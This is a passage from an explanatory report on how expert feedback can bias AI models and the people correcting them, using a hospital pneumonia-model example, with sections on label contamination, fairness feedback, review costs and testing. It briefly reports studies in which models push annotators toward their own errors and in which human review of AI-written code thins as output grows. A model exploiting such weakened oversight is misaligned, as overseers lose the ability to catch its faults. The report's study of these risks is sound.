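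## How feedback can bias the experts and the model

Correcting the pneumonia model's errors can change how much a radiologist trusts it, and her impression of it depends on which films the software shows her. Her corrections also add her mistakes to the training data, including those she made by following the model's advice.

### How correcting a model affects trust in it

Honeycutt and colleagues studied trust in three experiments. In the object-detection experiment, 107 online workers checked boxes that a simulated program had drawn around faces, and some of them also corrected the boxes. The program was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. The researchers told some people in each group that the program would learn from their feedback between rounds and added a 45-second pause for the supposed update.

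The results of this experiment are weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that detailed correction lowered trust and perceived accuracy. People who redrew boxes viewed the program's changes over the three rounds more negatively than the other group did. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, and the difference in how accurate they thought the program was narrowly missed significance. The clear drop in trust comes from the team's 2020 experiment, which supplied the data for two of the four groups in this one.

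Believing that the program was learning made no difference on any measure, as the researchers had predicted. They think redrawing a box makes an error memorable because it takes time and attention, whether or not the program learns from the correction. The position of a face is also a matter of fact, so a user who draws the right box is fixing a mistake rather than teaching the program her own opinion. However, when the people who heard about the updates were asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, their average rating was only 4.7 out of 7. Many of them were probably not convinced that the program was learning, so this is a weak test of whether that belief matters.

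The other two experiments used a task with more room for opinion. A program classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most to its answer. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the answer and rated the words, and some also chose better words. The type of feedback affected neither participants' trust in the program nor how accurate they thought it was, both among 144 online workers and among 94 computer science students, who saw the passages in varying orders. In both experiments, people thought the program was improving from round to round, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Participants in the face experiment had thought their program was getting worse.

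Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective each task was. People who consider which words matter most may gradually come to agree with the program's choices, while people who look for faces notice only its errors. But the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the text program gave reasons and the face program didn't. Radiologists do both kinds of work. They decide whether a mark is an old scar, which has a right answer, and which findings deserve the most weight, which is partly a matter of judgement. The same radiologist could therefore come to trust the model too little or too much.

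A hospital could detect either problem by asking its radiologists to estimate the model's recent accuracy and comparing their estimates with the real figure. If the estimates are wrong, it could show them the real figure, which also counts the films that needed no correction. Honeycutt and colleagues recommend designing feedback so that users feel they are influencing the model, not just reporting its mistakes. The experiments didn't test either remedy directly, and the contrast between faces and text supports the second only indirectly.

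### The order in which errors appear

The radiologist's opinion of the model might also depend on whether its first few answers were good. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw the system's strengths early were more prone to automation bias and made significantly more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), Nourani and colleagues wrote that one of their earlier studies had found that the order of right and wrong predictions affected people's understanding and performance more than explanations did.

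If order mattered as much when people correct explanations, the quality of the training data would depend partly on chance. But participants in the 2021 experiment chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) therefore used two experiments that were closer to explanatory interactive learning, with 713 participants in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a program had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face.

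In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct. One group saw the share of correct boxes rise from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, another saw the reverse, and a third saw 60% throughout. The three groups corrected the boxes almost equally well, and their final boxes overlapped the true position of the face by 75% or 76% on average.

The order in which people saw errors had a clear effect only for wrong boxes on hard photographs. In those cases, the final boxes of people who had seen most of the errors early overlapped the program's box by 19%, compared with 24% in each of the other groups. Seeing errors early therefore made people slightly more willing to reject bad explanations.

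The second experiment tested whether people's first impression of the program lasts after an update. The 354 participants were in three groups, which saw a first session with 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes correct. The researchers then told them that the program had learned from users' feedback and gave everyone the same second session. In that session, the groups agreed with the program 61% to 63% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Their ratings of trust and accuracy did not differ either.

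Order is a minor problem for this kind of correction, given these results. The same data suggest a larger problem, since people often dragged a correct box away from the face when the photograph was hard. In the first experiment, participants' final boxes on hard photographs overlapped the program's box by only 67% when that box was exactly right. The time limit and the blur must have contributed to this, but radiologists also have to judge unclear films. A "not sure" button would let them leave such films alone, although the experiments did not include one.

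To check for order effects, the hospital could compare how often radiologists accept wrong explanations after a run of good ones and after a run of bad ones. Pesenti and colleagues recommend showing cases in random order and telling users when the model has changed. Random order keeps errors from systematically clustering at one end of a session. The evidence for announcing updates is weaker because every participant in the second experiment heard about the update, so the effect of the announcement itself is unknown.

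### Cases that flatter the model

The choice of cases can mislead more than their order. If software selects the films the model is least certain about, the radiologist can misjudge how good the model is.

Suppose that 5% of the hospital's films show pneumonia hidden behind the heart, and the model confidently labels them all "normal", so the software never selects them for the radiologist to review. It selects films with faint haze at the edge of the lung instead, and she corrects the model on those. After a few rounds, the model labels these films correctly and produces sensible heatmaps. She concludes that it works well, although it still misses every pneumonia behind the heart.

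Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call this narrative bias. They demonstrated it with 1,041 artificial data points, of which 100 were red and formed 25 small clusters. A classifier that began with five labelled points found a few red clusters and then kept selecting points around their edges for labelling. By the end, it had found only a fraction of the clusters, although it performed well on the points it had selected.

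In their remedy, the program shows a global explanation, such as groups of similar cases, each with a typical example and the model's answer. The expert, not the program, then chooses the next case. A radiologist who sees a group described as "clear lungs, normal" might think of pneumonia behind the heart and look for a film that shows it. On the artificial data, this method produced a better classifier than selecting cases by uncertainty or at random, and it matched a classifier trained on all the data while using only some of the labels.

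In these tests, a program simulated the expert and always picked a misclassified point from the group it had chosen, which requires knowing the right answers in advance. A radiologist would have to search for the errors and could miss them in a broad group, because films with pneumonia behind the heart look much like clear ones. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that global explanations can be too rough and take more effort to read. They suggest alternating between cases chosen by the expert and cases chosen by the model.

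A random sample provides a simpler check. If 5% of films have the hidden problem, 100 random films will contain five on average, and the chance of getting none is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the model's accuracy is clearly lower on the random films than on recently selected ones, the selection is making the model look better than it is. Some of the random films would need a CT result, because the radiologist may miss the same pneumonias as the model.

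### Experts' shared errors

Hospitals often ask several experts to label the same case. A majority vote corrects most individual slips, but not mistakes the experts share. If three radiologists each mislabel 10% of films and their errors are independent, the vote is wrong on 2.8%. If they all learned the same wrong rule and mislabel the same films, the vote is still wrong on 10%, and their perfect agreement makes the labels look reliable.

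Shared beliefs about patients can enter the data in the same way. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how doctors' ideas about who is at risk influence who gets a diagnosis. If doctors believe a disease is rare in young women, they may test fewer of them and find fewer cases, and the records then appear to confirm the belief. A model trained on those records would learn the same belief, and its advice could strengthen it.

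An expert's mistake can affect a language model's answer without any retraining. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave models published case records together with a clinician's incorrect reasoning. The models' diagnoses got worse, and the models repeated harmful recommendations from the clinician. Some of these cases may have been in the models' training data, which would have helped them keep to the right diagnosis, so the true effect could be larger. A hospital could get a model's diagnosis both with and without the doctor's notes. If the two differed, a second doctor could review the case, since the difference alone would not show which diagnosis was right.

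To find training-label errors that the radiologists share, the hospital needs a source that does not depend on their opinions, such as later CT scans. It should compare labels and scans separately by age, sex and site, because an average over all patients can hide an error confined to one group. The brain-injury project's team found and reduced a hidden weakness by comparing the two campuses, which is some evidence for this approach. But scans are an imperfect check because doctors order them mainly for patients they suspect of being ill.

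### Labels influenced by the model's own advice

A radiologist who sees the model's answer before she labels a film may copy its mistake. If the hospital then uses her label for retraining, the model learns from its own error as though an expert had confirmed it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations in subjective tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they did make them more confident and moved the distribution of their labels towards the model's. Scoring the model against labels from people who saw the suggestions, instead of labels from unaided people, made it look much better than it was, raising its F1 score for some categories by as much as 0.56.

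Expertise may offer some protection against this bias. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes research by Ghai and colleagues in which showing a model's confidence led people who knew little about the subject to endorse its predictions. People can also stay critical of suggestions, as in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), where annotators corrected many labels suggested by a fixed model. The researchers worried more about models that learn from each annotator's own labels, because their suggestions might feed people's own biases back to them. After 40 labels, such models already differed from the fixed one on at least ten predictions. But annotators responded differently, and one accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted.

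An invented example shows how contamination can build up over repeated retraining. Every year, 100 patients have pneumonia behind the heart. Without advice, radiologists correctly label 70 of them. With advice, they follow the model on 60% of films and use their own judgement on the other 40%. Each retrained model finds 80% of the cases that the latest labels mark as pneumonia, because these cases are hard to learn. If *m* is the number that the current model finds:

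cases labelled = 0.6 × *m* + 0.4 × 70

cases the next model finds = 0.8 × cases labelled

The hospital trains the first model on labels made without advice, so that model finds 0.8 × 70 = 56 cases. The next year, radiologists see the model's answers before they label, and they mark 0.6 × 56 + 28 = 61.6 cases.

| Training labels | Cases labelled correctly, out of 100 | Cases the new model finds |
|---|---|---|
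| Made without advice | 70 | 56 |
| First year with advice | 62 | 49 |
| Second year with advice | 58 | 46 |
| Third year with advice | 56 | 45 |
| After many years | 54 | 43 |

The radiologists are as skilled as before, but their labels have got worse. The hospital would not notice this from the labels alone, since every new model finds 80% of the cases the radiologists mark. The decline depends on each new model missing some of the marked cases. If the models reproduced the labels perfectly, the first would find 70 cases and so would every later one.

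Overall accuracy can rise while such a bias grows. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an image classifier whose training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds, with the classifier itself labelling some of the new images. The classifier increasingly over-predicted "dog", and this bias grew faster when it supplied 80% of the new labels than when it supplied 50%. Average accuracy still improved, by 1.6% in the 80% case and 2.4% in the 50% case, because the classifier had more data to learn from.

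The best protection is to keep some labels that the model has not influenced. In the example, if radiologists labelled a random quarter of films without advice, the model would eventually find 48 cases instead of 43. More importantly, the hospital would see that radiologists mark 70 in every 100 of these cases without advice, but only 57 with it. If every radiologist records an answer before seeing the model's, the hospital has an unaided label for every film. It can train the model on these first answers, and use a changed answer only when a scan or a second reader supports the change.

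Theoretical work supports mixing in uncontaminated data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) shows that generative models can survive repeated training on their own output as long as every round includes real data. How well they do depends partly on the share of real data and on how fast bias in the data is corrected. The result is for models that generate data, in a much simpler setting than real training, so it supports the idea for diagnosis only by analogy.

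The hospital should also keep advised labels out of its test set. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found that the quality of labels made with a language model's help could change the conclusions of an evaluation and the results of training. It proposes that physicians review the labels, but acknowledges that physicians make calculation errors and disagree about ambiguous cases. Reviewers who see the model's label first may also be open to the same influence as the original annotators.

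Acting on a model's advice can bias even the recorded outcomes. Suppose a model warns that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat the patient in time. The record then shows worrying signs but no sepsis, and a retrained model may learn that the signs are harmless. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, warned that clinicians who act on an imperfect model change the data on which developers will later train it. Michigan Medicine's *Findings underscore the need to track individuals affected by machine learning predictions* adds that retraining can help at first and then make a model worse. The article recommends recording which patients' care a model has influenced, because their data may be unsuitable for training. For the pneumonia model, this means recording with each label whether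 the radiologist had seen the model's advice.

### Using feedback to make a model fairer

Some developers collect feedback specifically to remove bias. In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) asked members of the public to judge a model's decisions on loan applications. Participants could mark a decision as unfair and change how much weight the model gave to features such as income. The researchers then reversed each decision marked unfair, added these cases to the training data and retrained the model.

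One of their measures was the demographic parity ratio, which is the acceptance rate of the least accepted group divided by that of the most accepted. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.8 is a common minimum. In the first study, with 58 people, the pooled feedback improved the ratio slightly for all three protected features, from 0.76 to 0.77 for gender, from 0.46 to 0.47 for age, and from 0.65 to as much as 0.68 for marital status. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to between 65.0% and 66.1%, depending on how the researchers used the feedback.

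These participants could not see the effects of their feedback. In the second study, 66 people saw the fairness measures change after each response and could undo their latest one. The researchers then pooled everyone's feedback in a single model:

| Measure | Original model | Reversed decisions | Reversed decisions and new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Parity ratio for gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
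| Parity ratio for marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Parity ratio for age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Showing people the consequences therefore did not stop the pooled model from becoming less equal, especially by age. The second study used a different sample of loans and a fairer starting model, so the difference in results does not prove that the display did harm. Many participants also judged the same applications, which can add many conflicting labels to the training data.

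The participants may not have been aiming for equal acceptance rates. When asked what fairness meant in lending, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects their group, and 25 chose not disadvantaging protected groups. A third measure, which tests whether changing a person's gender, age or marital status would change the decision, stayed almost the same. In the first study, more people changed the weight of car ownership than that of any other feature. Taka and colleagues suggest that some people were thinking about whether applicants could afford the loan. A model adjusted to match such views can still accept fewer people from one age group.

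Pooling also hides differences between contributors. In the first study, the researchers built a separate model from each person's feedback, and feedback from about a quarter of the participants made the parity ratio for gender worse. A lender could run the same test on each contributor and calculate several fairness measures before and after every retraining. It would have to choose which measure matters, because the feedback does not determine that, and reject updates that breach a limit. These experiments show that the check can find a problem, but they did not test whether excluding or reweighting contributors would fix it.

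### Explanations of a biased model

Explanations can help people recognise discrimination without helping them avoid it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked 350 online participants to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers added invented details to real loan records and trained models to be biased against women. One model used gender directly. Another used attendance at a women's college as a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected one. In each set of ten applicants, the AI predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time.

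Some participants saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. These explanations helped people recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender directly, but not when it used the applicant's university instead. In both cases, people who saw explanations predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than people who saw only the AI's answer, so their decisions were less equal. One participant rejected a graduate of a women's college because "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

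Explanations also made the decisions more accurate by the researchers' measure, so a lender that checked only accuracy would have judged the explanations a success. Accuracy may have risen partly because the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so a decision that copied the model's bias could count as correct.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the AI had failed a standard test of equal treatment. Some participants in the university groups also learned which colleges were associated with women. In those groups, people who had explanations made more equal decisions after either disclosure. But all participants received a disclosure before the second set of applicants, so practice could account for some of the improvement. People who had both explanations and disclosures recognised the bias better than people who had neither.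 Their decisions were not significantly fairer, though, so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations.

Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions, even after they could no longer see the AI's predictions or explanations. If experts absorb a model's bias like this, the labels they make without its advice are not completely independent of the model. A hospital could include some labels from radiologists who have never used the model.

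In this experiment, comparing people's decisions for men and women, with and without explanations, revealed the problem, whereas asking them whether the model seemed fair would not have. Removing the bias from the model, where developers can, is safer than relying on each user to compensate for it.

Another experiment explained the AI's bias to the people using it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in the United States to grant or deny parole. The participants included equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to parole candidates of each sex and race, so neither sex nor race predicted reoffending. Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias, in an order that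 varied between people. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it disadvantaged and how much each feature contributed. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts.

Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. For each participant, the researchers calculated the gaps in accuracy between Black and white candidates and between men and women, ignoring which group was judged more accurately. The average gaps were smallest with the charts, which the researchers interpret as reduced bias. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and such gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows.

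The last column of the table gives the average gap to expect from luck alone, for a person who is right 60% of the time about every group:

| Condition | Decisions | Race gap, in points | Sex gap, in points | Gap from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | about 27 |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | about 19 |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | about 14 |

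The measured gaps are no larger than chance would ordinarily produce for an unprejudiced person. Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions in a simulation before the study, but this calculation suggests that those differences could explain the whole trend. The study therefore doesn't establish that the charts made anyone fairer.

The charts did make the system harder to use, with a usability score of 65 out of 100, compared with 73 for the AI without charts and 76 for deciding alone. Participants correctly identified the size of the AI's bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Repeating the study with the same number of decisions in each condition would test the charts fairly. A hospital that compares error gaps between patient groups before and after a change also needs equal numbers of patients in both periods,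 because a period with fewer patients will tend to show larger gaps by chance.

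## What the loop costs in time and money

Nearly every safeguard in the loop uses experts' time. While a radiologist records her own answer first, labels films without advice or studies an explanation, she can't read the next patient's film. The hospital also pays for computers and for staff to retrain the model, but researchers have published far more figures on time than on money.

### Six costs, in the order they fall

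1. Design takes expert hours before the system exists. The Aston workshop on chest X-ray interfaces occupied 30 people for a day. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an AI assistant at a Brussels hospital, which physicians reviewed for an hour before launch. None of the projects discussed here published a total for its experts' design hours.
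2. Annotation supplies the labels for training. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which collected human judgements to build AI stand-ins for the evaluators, people took about 57 seconds to judge each item. A model's suggestions can speed up such work, though they can also pass on its errors. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), they cut the average time to label a video from 190 to 146 seconds. For *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), researchers paid specially trained language teachers and examiners £22.59 an hour to write explanations.
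3. Reading explanations can add seconds or minutes. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, timed ten clinicians as they estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They took 17.2 seconds per image with the model's estimate alone and 19.6 seconds with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. In an older study, *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), students using a tutoring program looked at explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, but individual averages ranged from under a second to over two minutes.
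4. Corrections take time too, but software can reduce the work. CoExplain roughly halved the time people spent editing a model's rules. Shaeri, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals*, describe a tool for correcting how a model divides images into regions such as sky, trees and buildings. The tool copies each correction to similar regions in other images, and they report that it needs only a quarter to a third of the annotation effort of standard retraining.
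5. Retraining and revalidation recur with every new version. At the Brussels hospital, selected physicians try each new model in their real work before other staff get it. Griot and colleagues don't say how many hours this takes, and no other study discussed here measured it either. Their hospital's server cost $400,000, although it also serves other projects, and they estimate that a smaller model could run on hardware costing less than $50,000.
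6. Decisions become slower when experts check more. The most detailed measurements come from sleep medicine. No study discussed here measured what such delays cost patients.

### Explained and unexplained help in sleep scoring

Sleep clinics count arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Professional scorers find them in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and movement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of AI help with eight scorers who each had at least four years' experience.

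Each scorer worked on about three hours of sleep from each of the same four patients. For two patients, they scored the recording unaided and then checked their scoring against the AI's suggestions. For the other two, they had the suggestions from the start. In each pair, the suggestions came with explanations for only one patient. The explanations showed the AI's confidence over time, its threshold for suggesting an arousal, and the signals that had contributed most.

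The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a scorer misses arousals or marks false ones. The reference labels and the AI's training labels both came from routine clinical work.

| Help | Median minutes | Scorers' F1 | AI's F1 alone | Scorers' F1 as a share of the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 0.42 | 0.70 | 60% |
| Unexplained, from the start | 18 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Explained, from the start | 36 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 84% |
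| Unexplained, as a later check | 38 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 69% |
| Explained, as a later check | 66 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 90% |

The study's main finding is that explanations improved event-level performance by a median of about 30% when the AI served as a later check, which is the increase from 69% to 90% in the last column. The scorers' own F1 rose by only 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. The rest of the gain comes from the AI doing worse on the recording with explanations, which makes the scorers look better by comparison.

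Kraft and colleagues divided by the AI's score to adjust for how hard each recording was, but a recording that is harder for the AI may not be harder for people by the same amount. Every scorer also saw a given patient in the same condition, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of explanations from differences between patients.

The benefit also depends on the reference labels. When the researchers instead used a consensus of the experts' unaided scores, the average F1 was 0.57 both before and after the later check. The scorers had added many of the AI's suggestions, including false ones, and rarely deleted their own marks. The AI had therefore moved them towards the labelling style in its training data without making them more accurate against their colleagues' consensus. Those colleagues agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, so neither set of reference labels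 is clearly right.

The later check had a clearer advantage on the number of arousals per hour, the measure doctors usually rely on. Scorers who had unexplained help from the start counted 43% fewer arousals than the reference, while those who had an explained later check counted 14% fewer. The timing of the help significantly affected this undercounting, but explanations did not.

Explanations added 18 minutes per recording when help came from the start and 28 minutes when it came later. Each participant received €300 for about five and a half hours, or roughly €55 an hour, so the 28 minutes cost about €25. Routine use might be quicker, because the study required scorers to engage with the explanations, and the scorers sped up after the first few. The study gives no separate time for unaided scoring, so it can't show whether help from the start saved time compared with normal work.

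Six of the eight scorers preferred help from the start, and one gave confidence and speed as the reasons. They rated explained help 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness and 8.8 for trust, compared with 7.4 and 7.3 for unexplained help. One scorer finished a recording in five minutes by looking only at the places the AI had marked. The count was the most accurate in that condition because the AI happened to do well on that patient, but anyone who works this way will miss every arousal the AI misses.

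Kraft and colleagues suggest using faster help from the start for routine scoring and the explained check for audits, training and complex cases. If a clinic used the explained check for one recording in five and unexplained help from the start for the rest, the time per recording would probably average about 28 minutes, based on the median times (0.2 × 66 + 0.8 × 18), compared with 66 if every recording got the explained check.

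### The price of richer feedback

Experts can often give a reason quickly once they have studied a case. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took 419 seconds to compare two long chatbot answers and choose the better one. They took 455 seconds, 9% more, when they also marked passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons. They spent most of the time reading, which they had to do anyway. Similarly, a radiologist who has already recognised an old scar might need only a few seconds to outline it.

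A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite gave the researchers a training pair, with the answer before the change marked as worse and the answer after it as better. One comparison yielded about ten pairs instead of one, but most of the improvement did not depend on having more pairs. With 277 pairs from each kind of feedback, the richer feedback produced a model with an Elo rating of 1620, compared with 1465 for plain preferences. That difference means people would prefer the first model's answers about 71% of the time. Training on all 1,303 pairs raised the rating only to 1634. The ratings are imprecise because they come from 263 comparisons among seven models.

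Marking a region on an image costs more than giving the image a plain label. Tao and Shokri cite crowdsourcing prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box around part of an image. An image with both would cost 4.8 cents, the price of four plain labels. In their experiments, models trained with marked regions needed between a third and a tenth as many images. If one marked image replaces three images with plain labels, the developers lose money, and if it replaces ten, they save 60%. Most of these experiments used simple drawings, and the ratio of the two prices could be quite different for a radiologist.

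Developers can save more by requesting explanations for only some of the images. Tao and Shokri trained models on 100 drawings, 90 of cats and 10 of foxes, and tested whether the models had learned to use head shape. Accuracy was 57.3% without explanations, 65.7% with explanations for all the drawings and 64.2% with explanations for the foxes alone. At the quoted prices, explaining all 100 drawings would cost $3.60 and explaining the 10 foxes 36 cents, so explaining only the foxes achieved about four-fifths of the improvement at a tenth of the cost. With only 50 drawings, it achieved about a third of the improvement.

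Collecting people's reasons in their own words takes more time and money. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, people's spoken accounts of how they had reached their judgements were the most informative data for imitating them, but by far the most expensive to collect. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers drew out people's relevant experiences before asking them to label harmful content. The median session lasted 51.4 minutes, compared with 43.8 without this preparation. The researchers estimate that faster labelling could make up the extra time after about 48 items, but the gain in speed was not statistically significant and the estimate ignores fatigue.

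Older annotation studies sometimes claimed larger savings than they had measured. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) criticises a well-known comparison of 34 seconds to correct an outline with 108 seconds to draw one by hand. The first figure was measured, but the second was estimated from the speed of an earlier project. A fair test would time the same people on both methods. In their 2022 overview, Teso and colleagues advised developers to ask for detailed corrections only when labels were not enough, and Tao and Shokri's fox experiment supports that advice.

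### A budget per additional correct decision

In an invented budget, explanations add one minute to each of 1,000 films and raise the radiologists' accuracy by one percentage point. The hospital spends 1,000 minutes and gets ten more correct diagnoses:

1,000 minutes / (1,000 × 0.01) = 100 expert minutes per additional correct diagnosis

At the rate Kraft and colleagues paid, each one costs about €91, and a radiologist's time would probably cost more. That may be worth paying to find a missed pneumonia but not to avoid a short course of antibiotics. The assumed gain of one point may also be too high, because the average effect in Haag's meta-analysis was small.

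The hospital could instead show explanations only when the model is uncertain or the radiologist disagrees with it. If this applies to 150 of the 1,000 films, the saving depends on how many of the ten additional correct diagnoses come from those 150.

| Films with explanations | Extra minutes | Additional correct diagnoses | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 150 selected films | 150 | 8 | 19 |
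| 150 selected films | 150 | 5 | 30 |
| 150 selected films | 150 | 1 | 150 |

If the selected films account for eight of the ten gains, explaining the other 850 would take 850 minutes and add two correct diagnoses, or 425 minutes per diagnosis. Selection takes less time per correct diagnosis as long as the chosen 15% of films account for more than 15% of the gains. The last row shows the result when they don't, for instance because the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

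Selecting films also takes time, because the radiologist has to record her own answer for every film before she sees the model's to find where they disagree. If that takes ten seconds per film, it adds 167 minutes per 1,000 films, which is more than the explanations take. The hospital would also need explanations for a random sample of the films on which she and the model agree. With 50 such films, the total comes to 367 minutes, or about 45 minutes per additional correct diagnosis if the selected films account for eight of the ten additional correct diagnoses.

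The fixed time spent on design and revalidation matters most in small hospitals. If design and a year of revalidation take 100 expert hours, or 6,000 minutes, a hospital that explains all of its 1,000 films a year spends 700 minutes per additional correct diagnosis, while one with 20,000 films spends 130. These figures leave out any later benefit from retraining the model on the radiologists' corrections, which could make the loop worthwhile even if the explanations barely improve today's decisions.

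### Falling participation and tired reviewers

Retraining works only if experts keep sending corrections, and most requests for feedback go unanswered. During the Brussels assistant's one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 eligible answers, or 5.8%. The volume of feedback fell after the hospital opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. If radiologists corrected errors at the pilot's 5.8% rate, a pneumonia model that was wrong for 120 of 1,000 patients would receive about seven corrections.

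Griot and colleagues suggest that physicians often gave no feedback because they were busy, didn't have to respond, and found many answers good enough. Choosing a reason for a rating took an extra click and a comment took typing, so nearly half of the ratings came without a reason. Of the 18 comments, 13 accompanied negative ratings. Such feedback can reveal particular faults, but it is a poor measure of how often the assistant is right. The researchers recommend a simpler rating tool and automatic signals such as the time before a user's next question, although a quick next question could mean either satisfaction or frustration.

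Email requests did somewhat better in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, a randomised trial. The researchers sent 151 physicians 2,136 emails asking them to judge an AI's prediction that a patient would soon change treatment. They received replies to 254 emails (11.9%), and about half of the physicians never replied. Physicians disagreed with the AI in 17% of the replies. If developers had counted silence as agreement, they would have put the disagreement rate at about 2%, despite having no evidence about the 1,882 predictions that received no reply.

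Experts who do respond may become less careful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests cause decision fatigue, until reviewers approve by reflex. It warns that this can go unnoticed for a long time before a serious failure gets through. The paper bases this argument on earlier research, not new measurements, and no study discussed here tracked how experts' corrections of explanations deteriorate over a working day. Until someone does, a hospital has good reason to keep correction sessions short and request only the corrections it will use.

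### When reviewers cannot keep pace

The best evidence of what happens when AI output grows faster than the number of people checking it comes from software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output of code changes with AI. Code changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

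The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. The share of changes that the company had to reverse did not rise, so there was no visible harm by that measure. But someone has to notice a fault before a change is reversed, and with less human review, more faults may have gone unnoticed.

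*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in open-source AI projects, where reviewers made fewer comments per thousand lines of code as AI use grew, including on changes with no detectable AI involvement. People reviewed changes written with AI less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

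Adding another AI as a reviewer may not remove the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that it does. Interviews suggested that people adopt AI review because their workloads are heavy, so the survey can't show whether they would have struggled more without it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that rules for human oversight often list what overseers must do without considering whether they can do it at every decision. For example, if a hospital's radiologists have 120 minutes a day to review a model's answers and each answer takes two minutes, they can review 60. If the model starts producing 180 answers a day, reviewing all of them leaves 40 seconds each, which is too little for an explanation that takes a minute to read. The hospital would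 then have to pay for more reviewers, limit the model's output, or choose 60 answers to review properly and leave the other 120 unreviewed.

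## Testing the loop and monitoring it in use

If a hospital redesigns the screen, adds explanations and retrains its pneumonia model, and its radiologists make better decisions than they did a year earlier, any of those changes could be the cause, and so could the extra year of practice. To find out which one helped, the hospital has to compare groups that differ in only one respect.

### Separating the causes of an improvement

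A full test has five arms. The hospital can run it on old films if later scans confirmed the diagnoses and neither the model nor the radiologists have seen the films.

| Arm | Who decides | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Radiologist | The film |
| B | Model | Nothing, because no radiologist takes part |
| C | Radiologist | The film and the model's answer |
| D | Radiologist | The film, the answer and an explanation |
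| E | Radiologist | The same as in D, but from a model retrained on radiologists' corrections |

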